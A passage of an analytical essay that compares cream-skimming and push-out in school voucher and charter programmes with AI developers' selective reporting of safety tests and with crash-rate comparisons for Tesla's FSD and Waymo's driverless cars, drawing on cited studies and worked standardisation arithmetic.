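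Schools that set their own fees can also undo the weighting. In *Educational Vouchers and Cream Skimming* (2008), Epple and Romano found that tying the voucher to ability made little difference to cream-skimming if schools were otherwise unrestricted. When combined with limits on tuition, the same voucher kept the benefits of competition without increasing the separation of pupils. Epple and colleagues explain that the limits ban both fees on top of the voucher and rebates to parents. The limits probably matter because a school that controls its fees can keep offering able pupils a better deal, whatever the government pays. As of 2015, no country had tried this design.

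### Applying the premises to AI developers

An AI developer knows more about its cases than a school does, at least where the cases are tests, and is freer to leave them out. The premises about payment, buyers and the remaining cases are much weaker for AI developers.

Recognition is harder for a school, which has to guess from an interview or an old report which child will be hard to teach. A developer writes many of its own tests and can see a score before deciding whether to publish it. It could inflate its reported results this way even if all the tests were equally hard. Suppose ten equally good tests of the same skill give scores of 71, 73, 75 and so on up to 89, with the differences due to chance. The average of all ten is 80, but the average of the best five is 85. A school could do the same only by withdrawing pupils' marks after the exam. However, a developer often can't tell in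 advance which users will misuse a model, and a developer of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, may never find out. A developer also can't deliberately avoid testing for a danger that nobody has thought of.

The best evidence on Discretion comes from open-weight models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, but only about three quarters of the models had any fields specifically about safety. How much a card covered depended more on which company wrote it than on the model's popularity or technical features. European and Californian laws require developers to disclose safety risks, but Chae and colleagues note that these laws apply mainly to models trained with very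 large amounts of computing power. These findings are evidence that developers can leave things out, but not that any did so to hide bad results. Large companies may also report differently on their flagship models.

A developer's freedom to choose which tests to report is arguably more limited than a school's freedom to choose pupils. When a school turns a child away, nobody will ever see how the child would have done there, whereas a developer that leaves a test out of its report cannot stop other people with access to the model from running it. Developers have the most control over results for versions they never release and tests that outsiders cannot obtain.

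AI tests, like pupils, differ in how favourable their results are likely to be, but the favourable test is not always the easy one. A model also looks safe if it fails a very hard test of a dangerous skill. The formula for a pupil's effect on the school average also applies to a test's effect on an average score, so dropping one bad result out of ten matters far more than dropping one out of a thousand. The peer effect doesn't carry over, because a model does no better on one question when the other questions are easy. A critic could add that a test's difficulty depends on the model. A question that this year's model can't answer may be trivial for the next, so a test chosen to make a developer's models look safe may soon stop doing so.

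The idea of a flat reward fits AI developers less well than schools. Nobody pays a developer a fixed sum per test, and in deployment it sets its own prices, so it can charge more to customers who cost more to serve. The nearest equivalent to a voucher is a flat monthly subscription, which brings in the same amount from a user who asks for recipes as from one who needs constant monitoring. For tests, the reward is the reader's confidence. That reward is flat if readers are as impressed by 95 per cent on an easy test as by 95 per cent on a demanding one. Specialists will be less impressed by the easy test, so a developer that writes for them has some reason to use the demanding one.

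The motive to select also depends on who reads safety results. Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation, which they measured by counting keywords about safety and governance. Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. If people who choose models pay so little attention to safety documents, a flattering document will win few users, and developers have only a weak version of the motive that drives a school to improve its league-table position. The motive may still exist, because a keyword count can't distinguish a reassuring document from an alarming one, and regulators, journalists and large corporate customers may read more closely than people who download open models.

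Critics of vouchers worry about the pupils whom selective schools leave behind, but a test is not harmed when a developer leaves it out. No law assigns developers a fixed set of tests, as a Swedish municipality is assigned its children, and no default provider takes on the tests they omit. This removes one of the two harms of selection but makes the other harder to see. Pupils whom one school avoids appear in another school's results, where an official who adds up all the schools will find them, whereas the result of an omitted test may not appear in anyone's figures. If that test would have revealed a danger, the people who use the model, or whom others harm with it, bear a risk that no one has measured.

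### Reasons to publish bad results

Developers also have reasons to include hard cases. These are arguments about incentives, and they do not establish how any company behaves.

Some customers need to know how a model handles hard cases. A hospital or bank that expects attacks on its systems has little use for a refusal rate based on polite requests, and it may run its own tests before it signs a contract. A developer that wants its business is better off finding the weaknesses first. This incentive covers only the risks that concern customers, though. A bank will ask about fraud, but it has no special reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

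A reputation for candour is valuable if readers can catch a developer that lacks one. Let *G* be what a developer gains by omitting a bad result, *L* what it would lose if the omission came out, and *q* the chance of that happening. Omission pays if

*G* > *q* × *L*

If exposure would harm a developer ten times as much as hiding an unfavourable result would benefit it, hiding the result is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. That chance may be high for a public test on a released model, because any competitor can repeat the test. For an internal test on a version that never left the company, it may be close to zero unless an employee speaks out. Developers therefore have the least incentive to disclose unfavourable results from internal tests, where outsiders depend most on their disclosure.

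Fear of lawsuits could encourage a developer to disclose dangers or to avoid looking for them. A developer that knew of a danger and kept quiet would look bad in court. But a published finding also proves that the developer knew, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company never ran the test. Where the law punishes developers more for dangers they knew about than for those they never discovered, it encourages them to leave hard cases untested.

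Alarming results can also be good publicity. A company that announces a model with worrying skills shows that the model is powerful, and may look responsible for disclosing them. Schools, by contrast, gain nothing by advertising their failures. A developer's choice of results might therefore exaggerate some dangers while playing down others. A frightening result about capability may attract investors, whereas evidence that existing safeguards fail is more likely to put customers off.

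### Selection without intent

A provider with an incentive to select may not act on it, and its cases may be skewed even if nobody intended that. Chakrabarti, in *Do Vouchers Lead to Sorting under Random Private School Selection?*, studied the early years of Milwaukee's voucher programme, from 1990 to 1994. Participating schools had to accept every applicant, or choose at random if they had too many, and to take the voucher as full payment. Successful and unsuccessful applicants did not differ significantly, which suggests that the schools followed these rules. Sorting still occurred, even though the schools could not choose their pupils. Families with more educated and more involved parents were more likely to apply, and accepted pupils from poorer families were less likely to enrol, probably because their families learned of costs such as transport only after acceptance.

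An AI developer can also produce a flattering report without intending to. Tests that need human experts cost more than questions a computer can mark, and a team with a release date may run only what it can finish in time. The engineers may reuse last year's tests because the software already works. If the slow and expensive tests are also the most likely to expose a problem, the published results will look too good, although nobody chose the tests for that reason.

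Omissions caused by cost or haste follow a different pattern from omissions meant to flatter. A hurried team is likely to skip expensive tests whatever they would have found, while a team that wants to look good is likely to leave out bad results even when the tests were cheap and already complete. The reason for an omission doesn't change how much it misleads readers, but it does change the remedy. More time and money would help the hurried team, while the other would need a rule requiring it to publish every result.

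## Which pupils voucher and charter schools admit and which they lose

For a pupil to attend a voucher school, the family has to apply, the school has to accept, the family has to take up the place, and the pupil has to stay. Only acceptance is entirely up to the school, though a school can also discourage applications or make a pupil so unwelcome that the family gives up. Most records show where a pupil ended up but not whose decision it was. Cream-skimming and push-out are claims about what the school did, so a study can support them only if it can distinguish the school's decisions from the family's.

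### Chile and Ohio, where private schools could choose

From 1981, Chile's government paid private schools that charged no fees the same sum per pupil as municipal schools, and private schools could reject applicants. Hsieh and Urquiola's *When Schools Compete, How Do They Compete?* found no gain in average results, but it did find that better-off pupils had left the public schools in large numbers.

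To do this, they compared the public school pupils in each municipality with all the pupils there. The larger the private share in a municipality, the further its public school parents fell below the local average in income and education. If private schools had drawn a random mix of pupils, this gap would not have grown with private enrolment. Where private enrolment was one standard deviation higher, the relative income of public school parents was about 0.4 standard deviations lower, and the relative maths scores of public schools were lower by a similar amount.

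Those comparisons each use a single point in time, so private schools may have opened where public schools were already weak. Hsieh and Urquiola therefore also looked at changes between 1982 and 1988. Public schools' results relative to the rest of the municipality generally worsened more where private enrolment grew more. But they had no comparable figures for changes in parents' income, and a fall in relative results could also mean that public schools were getting worse. Sorting is the more likely explanation because it accounts for both the family backgrounds and the results.

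It is less clear whether schools or parents did the sorting. Hsieh and Urquiola cite research by Gauri which found that most private schools in Chile screened children, using admissions tests or parent interviews. But parents also wanted good classmates for their children, and enrolment figures cannot show how much of the movement each group caused.

The Chilean result need not hold elsewhere. Hsieh and Urquiola cite Bettinger's study of Michigan, where charter school pupils had lower scores than pupils in neighbouring public schools. They suggest that richer American families can already get into good public schools by choosing where to live, so poorer families have the most to gain from a choice programme. Chile ran its public schools centrally before it introduced vouchers, so its middle-class families probably had less chance to sort themselves this way.

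Ohio's EdChoice programme began in 2006–07 and initially offered vouchers to children assigned to public schools with poor state ratings. Participating private schools kept their own admission standards. A family first had to win a place at a school, which then applied for the voucher on the child's behalf. *Evaluation of Ohio's EdChoice Scholarship Program* (Figlio and Karbownik, 2016) compared pupils who moved to private schools with eligible pupils who stayed. About 85 per cent of the movers had been economically disadvantaged at some point, against about 95 per cent of the stayers. The movers' earlier test scores were also higher, by about half the gap between black and white pupils, a common yardstick in American research.

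Figlio and Karbownik think the admission rules almost certainly contributed, because schools could turn weaker pupils away and a complicated process favours motivated families. Their inference is reasonable, but they compared voucher users with non-users, and they would have had to compare accepted and rejected applicants to show what the schools did. They also had to leave out children who entered private school in kindergarten, since those children had no public school record.

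The pupils who stayed in public schools seem not to have suffered. Figlio and Karbownik found that pupils in public schools near the cut-off for voucher eligibility did modestly better once vouchers became available, even though some of their stronger schoolmates had left. The gain was zero in some versions of the analysis, and it may not hold for the worst schools, which were far from the cut-off. The estimate combines all the effects of voucher availability, so losing classmates could still have done some harm that other effects offset.

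### Milwaukee and Florida, where the rules favoured poorer pupils

Milwaukee's early voucher programme admitted pupils at random, so schools had little control over whom they took. It was open only to families with incomes up to 175 per cent of the poverty line, and the application form did not ask for a child's past scores or the parents' education. Since accepted and rejected applicants did not differ significantly, the sorting that Chakrabarti found came mainly from families' own choices.

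With other characteristics held at their averages, a child whose mother had a college degree was 21 percentage points more likely to apply than one whose mother had dropped out of high school. Parents who contacted their child's school most often were 31 points more likely to apply than those who never did. The highest and lowest income groups differed by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Chakrabarti also compared applicants with non-applicants from the same public school and got similar results, so the pattern does not come from a few public schools that encouraged their pupils to leave.

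The evidence that income affected whether pupils enrolled after being offered a place is weaker, since the estimate was statistically significant in only six of 13 versions of the main analysis. Studying application, acceptance and enrolment separately can show at which stage each difference appears. It cannot rule out that a school influenced who applied, for instance by being more helpful to some callers than others.

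Florida's tax-credit scholarship, which was for low-income families, tended to attract weaker pupils, the opposite of cream-skimming. Figlio, Hart and Metzger (2010), in *Who uses a means-tested scholarship, and what do they choose?*, matched applications to state school records and found that participants tended to be weaker pupils from poorly performing schools. Figlio's report for the state covering 2008–09, *Evaluation of the Florida Tax Credit Scholarship Program* (2010), found that participants came from poorer families than other pupils on free or reduced-price lunches. They also tended to be among the weakest pupils in the public school they had left, whether that school was good or bad.

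Unlike in Ohio, a Florida family could get the voucher before it had a place at a private school. Figlio and Karbownik suggest that this may help explain why stronger pupils used the vouchers in Ohio and weaker ones in Florida. But eligibility also depended on family income in Florida and on the rating of the local school in Ohio, so comparing the two states can't show which rule made the difference. Parents whose children are struggling also have the most reason to look for another school, which could produce Florida's pattern whichever pupils private schools preferred.

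### Disadvantaged compared with whom

Supporters and critics of vouchers often draw opposite conclusions from the same programmes. In one such exchange, described in Education Next's *Vouchers Tend to Serve the Less Advantaged*, Patrick Wolf said that voucher pupils are considerably more likely to be poor and low-achieving than the average public school pupil in their area. Douglas Harris replied that vouchers tend to serve the better-off part of the eligible population, even when only low-income families are eligible.

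In Ohio, pupils who used EdChoice vouchers were very disadvantaged compared with pupils statewide, but better off than the eligible pupils who stayed in public schools. About 85 per cent of users had a history of poverty. The remaining 15 per cent had none, compared with about 5 per cent of eligible pupils who stayed, so better-off pupils were roughly three times as common among users. A legislator can use the statewide comparison to judge whether the money reaches poor families. The comparison with eligible pupils is closer to the question of cream-skimming, because a school in the programme could not have used a voucher to admit an ineligible pupil.

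The Education Next article counts ten studies that compared voucher applicants or participants with the eligible population. It classes the applicants or participants as more advantaged in two studies, less advantaged in four and mixed in four. This is evidence against the claim that vouchers always attract the best-off families, but three of the four studies with less advantaged applicants are about Florida, so they are closer to one result than to three independent ones. The article's table also omits Ohio's EdChoice programme.

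Its author, Corey DeAngelis, worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but one of the errors in his table goes against his conclusion. He lists Milwaukee's applicants as having higher prior test scores, but Chakrabarti found no significant difference in reading, and the difference in maths was no longer significant after she controlled for the pupil's school and year of the test. Many pupils had no earlier scores.

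Comparing enrolled pupils with eligible pupils still mixes families' decisions with schools' decisions. To isolate a school's decisions, a researcher would compare the applicants it accepted with those it turned away, as Chakrabarti could in Milwaukee. Most programmes don't collect that information, so the larger studies rely on pupils' movements between schools.

### Who moves in

Indiana has unusually good records for studying which pupils private schools admit and lose. Almost all pupils take the state's tests, including those in private schools that accept vouchers, so researchers can follow a child from one kind of school to the other. The voucher programme was also large, with 34,299 pupils in 2016–17. Waddington, Zimmer and Berends (2024) used these records in *Cream Skimming and Pushout of Students Participating in a Statewide Private School Voucher Program* to look for selection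 both when pupils entered private schools and when they left.

According to a summary by the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, the study used data from eight school years, 2010–11 to 2017–18, and focused on pupils who changed schools. The researchers called unavoidable changes, such as those after a child finishes elementary school, structural moves and all others non-structural. They counted both kinds when studying entry to private schools, because a private school could recruit a strong pupil at either point.

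They then asked whether pupils who were attractive to schools were especially likely to move with a voucher. They counted pupils as high-achieving if their scores were above their own school's average that year. They also looked at whether pupils had been suspended or expelled, had special needs or were still learning English. They compared voucher users with similar pupils who were eligible for a voucher but changed schools without using one. This comparison matters because families who change schools may differ from families who stay, even when no voucher is involved.

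Waddington and colleagues did not find that high achievers were over-represented among pupils who moved with vouchers, as they would be if private schools were taking the best pupils. Nor did they find that private schools drew off pupils who were better behaved or cheaper to teach. These findings are more convincing because the study compared pupils with their own schoolmates, and a school can lose its best pupils even if none of them is above the state average.

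*A Descriptive Analysis of Cream Skimming and Pushout* (Kho, Zimmer and McEachin, 2022) uses statewide records from Tennessee and North Carolina to study charter schools, magnet schools and public schools that accept pupils from outside their area. High achievers were no more likely than others to enter charter schools, but they were up to 18 percentage points more likely to enter magnet schools, which are public schools with specialised programmes and often selective admissions.

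The magnet schools are not necessarily cream-skimming, because a school that openly selects pupils for an advanced programme is like a music school that auditions its applicants. The public schools those pupils came from have still lost strong pupils.

A charter school can cream-skim without taking in an unusual number of strong pupils, because its applicants may differ from the pupils who don't apply. Suppose half the pupils in a district are strong and half are weak, but the weak ones are keener to move, so 30 strong pupils and 70 weak ones apply to a charter school. If the school finds ways to admit all the strong applicants but only 30 of the weak ones, its entrants will be half strong and half weak, just like the district. A researcher who looked only at which pupils moved would find no sign of skimming, although the school admitted every strong applicant and only 43 per cent of the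 weak ones. Kho, Zimmer and McEachin therefore go too far in their Education Next article, *Evaluating Claims that Charter Schools Practice “Cream Skimming” and “Pushout”*, when they argue that their data rule out systematic cream-skimming by charter schools. They reason that skimming would have to show up as an unusual number of strong pupils among the entrants.

This example is invented, and a lottery should prevent it in an oversubscribed charter school. It is a more serious possibility in Indiana, where private schools generally set their own admission criteria. The null results are good evidence that these programmes did not drain public schools of their best pupils, but weaker evidence about how the voucher and charter schools treated applicants.

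### Who moves out

The Indiana records do show a difference in which pupils leave. This counts only non-structural moves, since pupils who have finished a school's last grade have to leave anyway. Pupils who scored below their school's average were compared with two other groups, and the size of the gap differed between the two comparisons.

Low-achieving voucher pupils were 3 to 9 percentage points more likely to leave their private schools than high-achieving voucher pupils were. But low achievers also change schools more often in the public sector. FutureEd's *Are Private Schools Pushing Out Weak Voucher Students?* reports that low-achieving voucher pupils were only 1 to 3 points more likely to leave than similar pupils in traditional public schools. The smaller gap is the better guide to whether private schools are unusual, because the larger one includes some movement that probably happens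 everywhere.

Even the smaller gap could arise without schools pushing pupils out. The Fordham Institute lists other reasons for leaving, such as trouble making friends, a long journey or work that is too hard. A family unhappy with a voucher school can also return to its local public school, whereas a family unhappy with a public school may have to move house or find another school with room. That difference alone could make voluntary departures more common among voucher pupils. But an average gap of 1 to 3 points could also come from a few schools that remove many weak pupils and a large majority that remove none.

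Pupils with special needs and pupils learning English usually cost more to teach. If schools were removing pupils mainly to save money, the pattern would probably be clearer among these groups than among low achievers in general. Waddington and colleagues did not find strong evidence that private schools were pushing out either group. This fits better with schools that care about test scores or academic standards, or with pupils who leave because they can't keep up.

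Kho, Zimmer and McEachin found no sign that charter schools pushed out low achievers, but pupils with a past suspension or expulsion were more likely to leave a charter school than pupils without one, by 23 percentage points in Tennessee and 15 in North Carolina. The other types of school showed no such pattern. These gaps are much larger than those in Indiana and harder to explain by ordinary turnover, though a family may also decide to leave a strict school after its child has been in trouble there. The Indiana study could not test for the same pattern because it had suspension and expulsion records only for public schools.

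A more specific accusation is that schools remove weak pupils just before the state tests so that their scores don't count. Kho and colleagues checked whether pupils who left during the school year were especially likely to leave shortly before testing, and found no evidence of this in charter schools or any other type of school. This is evidence against removal timed to the tests, but that is only one of several ways to keep pupils out of the tested group. The finding provides little evidence about removal at other times. A school has no reason to wait until spring to remove a disruptive child, and it can also suggest over the summer that the child would be happier elsewhere.

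In *Life After Vouchers*, Carlson, Cowen and Fleming followed more than 1,000 pupils who left Milwaukee's voucher programme for public schools. About a third of the voucher pupils sampled left within four years, and those who left were disproportionately poor, black and low-achieving. Low achievers tended to move to weaker public schools than the typical public school pupil attended. Yet the leavers' test scores rose by about 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations on average after the move, and low achievers gained somewhat more than high achievers.

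If these pupils did better in public schools, some families may have been right to leave. But some of the gain could be a rebound, since a family is most likely to move a child after an unusually bad year, a possibility Carlson and colleagues discuss. A private school that pressed a weak pupil to leave has still passed a hard case to the public schools, even if the pupil was better off for going. Nearly a third of the leavers first appeared in public schools in ninth grade, the usual start of high school, and many of these may have left only because they had reached the top grade of their old school.

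### Writing to the schools

The studies of pupils' movements cannot separate a school's preferences from a family's. Bergman and McFarlin (2020), in *Education for All?*, avoided this problem by using fictitious families. They ran an *audit study*, in which researchers send enquiries that differ in one trait and see whether the replies differ. Posing as parents, they emailed 6,452 charter schools and public schools open to choice, in 29 states and Washington, D.C. Each email asked whether anyone could apply to the school and how.

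Some emails gave no further details about the child. Others included a randomly chosen sentence about the child's behaviour, grades or disability. The disability emails mentioned an individualised education programme (IEP), the legal document that sets out the help a disabled pupil must receive. Chalkbeat's *Want a charter school application?* (2018) quotes one: "Her IEP says she has to be taught in a separate room." The child's sex and the parents' names, which suggested different ethnic backgrounds, also varied at random.

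Bergman and McFarlin ran the experiment twice. In late 2014 they wrote only to charter schools. In early 2018 they paired each of 2,169 charter schools with the nearest public school in the same district that started at the same grade, and sent both schools in a pair the same message from the same fictitious parent. In each round, every school received two different versions of the email, three or four weeks apart. Both rounds produced similar findings, so they combined the results.

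| What the email said about the child | Reply rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 53 per cent |
| Poor behaviour | 7.0 points lower |
| Needs teaching in a separate classroom | 5.2 points lower |
| Bad grades | 2.4 points lower |
| Good grades and good attendance | No difference |

Schools would reply to about 530 of every 1,000 plain enquiries, but to about 460 of every 1,000 about a badly behaved child. The reply rate was 2 percentage points lower for emails with Hispanic-sounding names than for others, and the evidence of a lower rate for black-sounding names was weaker. Mentioning good grades did not raise the reply rate, perhaps because schools don't much trust parents' praise for their own children.

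Bergman and McFarlin found that charter schools and ordinary public schools were both less likely to answer a parent who mentioned a child's bad behaviour or bad grades, but they differed on disability. Charter schools were 7 percentage points less likely to answer an email about a child who needed a separate classroom than a plain enquiry, while public schools answered both equally often. Among "no-excuses" charter schools, which have strict discipline and often very good results, the drop was 10 percentage points.

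Because the emails went out at random, family preferences can't explain these differences. Schools might still reply less often without meaning to turn pupils away, because a question about a child with complicated needs is harder to answer and a secretary might pass it to a colleague who forgets it. This is a poor explanation for the charter schools' response to disability, since public schools got the same question and their reply rate didn't drop. It is harder to rule out for the emails about behaviour, which both types of school answered less often.

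Cost is a plausible motive, since a child with a severe disability can cost more than ten times as much to educate as other pupils. In states that reimburse a large share of the actual cost, such as Wisconsin and Michigan, charter schools answered emails that mentioned a disability as often as those that didn't. This supports the argument that paying more for hard cases reduces selection, though these states may differ from others in more than their funding. Bergman and McFarlin also found a result that fits the cost explanation less well: charter schools that belong to a larger district, and so can share the expense of a costly pupil with other schools, were no more likely to reply than those that had to bear it alone.

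An unanswered email also doesn't amount to a refused place, since a real parent might telephone, write again or turn up at the school. A reply may itself be discouraging, so the reply rate alone could understate how differently schools treat people. The experiment shows that schools respond differently to easy and hard cases before anyone has applied, but not how many children ended up elsewhere as a result. It did not include private schools, which generally have more freedom over admissions than the schools that received the emails.

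If a school puts some families off at the enquiry stage, even a fair admission lottery chooses only among the families who remain. Bergman and McFarlin note that comparing the lottery's winners and losers still gives a sound estimate of the school's effect on its applicants. That effect might not hold if the school had to take an ordinary share of the pupils who are hardest to teach.

### The new universal programmes

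Most of this evidence comes from programmes for poor families or for pupils in weak schools. Since 2022 several American states have opened their programmes to nearly everyone, often through education savings accounts, which parents can also spend on things like tutoring and textbooks. Texas has joined them with a programme that offers around $1 billion, according to PBS's *The private school choice boom leaves behind many kids in public school*. Eligible pupils in these states now include those from rich families and those already in private schools, so comparing users with eligible pupils no longer means comparing them only with other poor pupils or pupils in weak schools, as it did in Milwaukee and Ohio.

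Many of the new users did not come from public schools. Education Week (2026) reported in February that former public school pupils received less than a third of the money in at least nine states. Their share was about 30 per cent in Alabama, Florida and Indiana, but 12 per cent in Arkansas, 6.8 per cent in Iowa and 3 per cent in New Hampshire. In the first year of the Arkansas programme, 64 per cent of participants were already in private school and another 31 per cent were starting kindergarten, according to FutureEd's *The New Wave of Public Funding of Private Schools Explained*.

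A voucher for a child already at a private school does not take a pupil out of a public school. Any selection happened earlier, when the school admitted the child or the family decided it could afford the fees. Programmes that fund such children may therefore do less immediate harm to the pupils who stay in public schools than critics expect, at least through the loss of classmates. But they make a misleading comparison more likely. If a state publishes its voucher pupils' average score next to the public school average, much of the difference will reflect families who had chosen and paid for private education before the voucher existed.

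Programme rules still affect who benefits. Utah accepts applications from anyone but gives priority to low-income families, and Education Week (2024) reported that in the first year nobody with an income above twice the poverty level received an account. Florida and Arizona fund every eligible applicant. FutureEd's *Early Returns* points out that funding doesn't guarantee a place even there, because private schools have their own entry requirements and limited seats. The figures on these programmes so far mostly cover who receives the money and include little about whom the schools turn away.

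It may become harder to find out which pupils voucher schools admit and lose. The Indiana study depended on a common test for public and private pupils, but Education Week (2026) reported in January that only Indiana and Iowa, among eight of the first states with universal programmes, require participants to take the state tests. Arkansas, Florida, Ohio and West Virginia require some test, but schools can often choose one from an approved list. A rougher comparison is still possible in those states. In his evaluation of the earlier Florida programme, Figlio converted scores from different tests into national percentile ranks, which works if the tests' publishers based their rankings on similar national samples.

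## Which uses of AI developers take on and which they leave

AI developers choose where to deploy their systems, much as schools choose which pupils to admit. Users also affect the mix of cases. For example, a driver decides when to switch on an automated system, so a favourable mix may not be the developer's doing.

Self-driving cars are a good test case because companies have to report crashes to the American government, some roads are much more dangerous than others, and human drivers on the same roads provide a comparison. Few other uses of AI offer all three.

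### How a permit shapes a crash record

Engineers call the conditions in which an automated car is designed to drive its *operational design domain*. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also needs a state permit to operate in California. An early permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) covered parts of two counties and only roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, and allowed driving in rain and light fog. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that in November 2025 the department extended the permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California.

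Weather limits also change the case mix. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and flooding. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) describes another pause five days later, ahead of more storms. Stopping was probably the safe decision, but it kept the worst driving days out of Waymo's record, while human drivers' records include them.

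The distortion from weather alone is probably small. Suppose people drive 5 per cent of their miles on stormy days and crash twice as often per mile on those days. Their average crash rate is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05 times their fair-weather rate. A driverless fleet that drove as well as people but stayed parked on stormy days would look about 5 per cent safer.

Road types are harder to rank, because a road that is easy for people may be hard for a machine. People crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets. Yet on 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets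 too. The DMV's finding does not show that Waymo crashes more than people do on freeways, but a good record on city streets had not shown that its cars were safe on freeways.

### Tesla and the average driver

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and follows a route, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Electrek reports that Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, an eightfold difference.

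The cars themselves and the way crashes are counted, rather than where people use FSD, account for some of the difference. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks many of the safety features of a new Tesla. In a letter to the federal road safety regulator, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators add that the two collision counts use different criteria. Tesla counts its own crashes if an airbag deploys, but the federal figures it uses count crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are milder.

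Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety data supporting its application for approval in Europe, allows a fairer comparison. It sets FSD against newer Teslas that people drove themselves, with features such as automatic emergency braking, and it separates the results by type of road. These are the North American figures for January to October 2025:

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles |
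|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63.1% | 45.7% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 10.5% | 10.1% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 22.1% | 33.0% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4.3% | 11.3% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Over all roads together, FSD had 0.200 major collisions per million miles and manual driving had 0.507, so FSD's rate was 61 per cent lower. But FSD did far more of its driving on highways, where both rates are lowest. We can recompute its rate as if it had driven the same mix of roads as the manual fleet, which is standardisation in its simplest form:

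0.457 × 0.118 + 0.100 × 0.144 + 0.330 × 0.383 + 0.113 × 0.597 ≈ 0.262

Once the road mix is matched, FSD's rate of major collisions per mile is 48 per cent lower than that of newer Teslas driven manually, which means the manually driven cars had about 1.9 times as many. Before matching, they had about 2.5 times as many as FSD, and the average driver had about eight times as many. The choice of comparison group therefore changes the result more than the road mix does.

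The figure of 1.9 could still be too high. Tesla acknowledges that the data don't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or manoeuvre difficulty, and that drivers may choose to use FSD when conditions are better. Koopman also mentions reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare. If so, some of the hardest stretches move from FSD's record to the manual one, which resembles push-out. Tesla guards against this by counting a crash as FSD's if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds, so Tesla counts a crash ten seconds after a handover as manual driving, even though the regulator wants it reported. The figures also describe FSD with a person supervising it, so they cannot show how FSD would do alone.

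Tesla appears to adjust for road type by publishing separate highway and non-highway figures for the average American driver, but it estimated the split because the federal data contain no breakdown that matches its own. Tesla says it assumed that the national collision rate differs between highways and other roads in the same proportion as the rate for its own manually driven cars.

Raw comparisons can also make a company look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. Human drivers would have had roughly four crashes over that distance by one of the article's benchmarks, and 1.6 by the other. But robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that most people would never report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from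 2021 to 2024 and judged only 22 per cent serious enough for a person to report to the police. If that share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would be that serious. The true share may be higher, because a 2025 rule change removed some of the most trivial incidents from the reports. Fourteen crashes are also too few for a firm conclusion either way.

### Waymo and local drivers

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same places. It starts with police crash records and mileage for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways. It then reweights the human figures to match where in each city its cars drive, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the count of human injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported.

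Injury crash rates vary widely by place. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below the local human rate but only 66 per cent below the Phoenix one. Adjusting for place therefore makes Waymo's San Francisco record look better, while adjusting for road type makes Tesla's record look worse. A company that drives in difficult places has good reason to want the adjustment for place.

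Waymo's research team first used these methods in peer-reviewed studies. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first study covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, but only 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police. A second study, covering 56.7 million miles, broke the results down by type of crash. Waymo's latest figures, which run to June 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles and show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

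An independent analysis supports the main result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68 per cent overall but 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one, though on a small sample. The San Francisco figure and Waymo's 90 per cent could both be right, because they measure different crashes over different periods.

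The comparison between Waymo and human drivers doesn't adjust for several differences. Crashes are more common late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't match its driving to human driving by time of day or separate out stormy days. Human drivers also have older cars on average, though this seems to matter little. An insurance study covered in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. The human average also includes people driving drunk or half asleep, so doing better than average doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

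Differences in night driving and a few storms are very unlikely to explain Waymo's whole advantage. Human drivers had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 0.67. If Waymo drove no better than people, its miles would have to be more than five times safer to drive than human miles in the same parts of the same cities, for reasons the adjustment misses. The result is strong evidence about surface streets in the cities Waymo serves, but not about driving in snow, because those cities get hardly any.

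Nobody can make the same calculation for Waymo's competitors. IIHS points out that companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

### Why regulators want companies to start small

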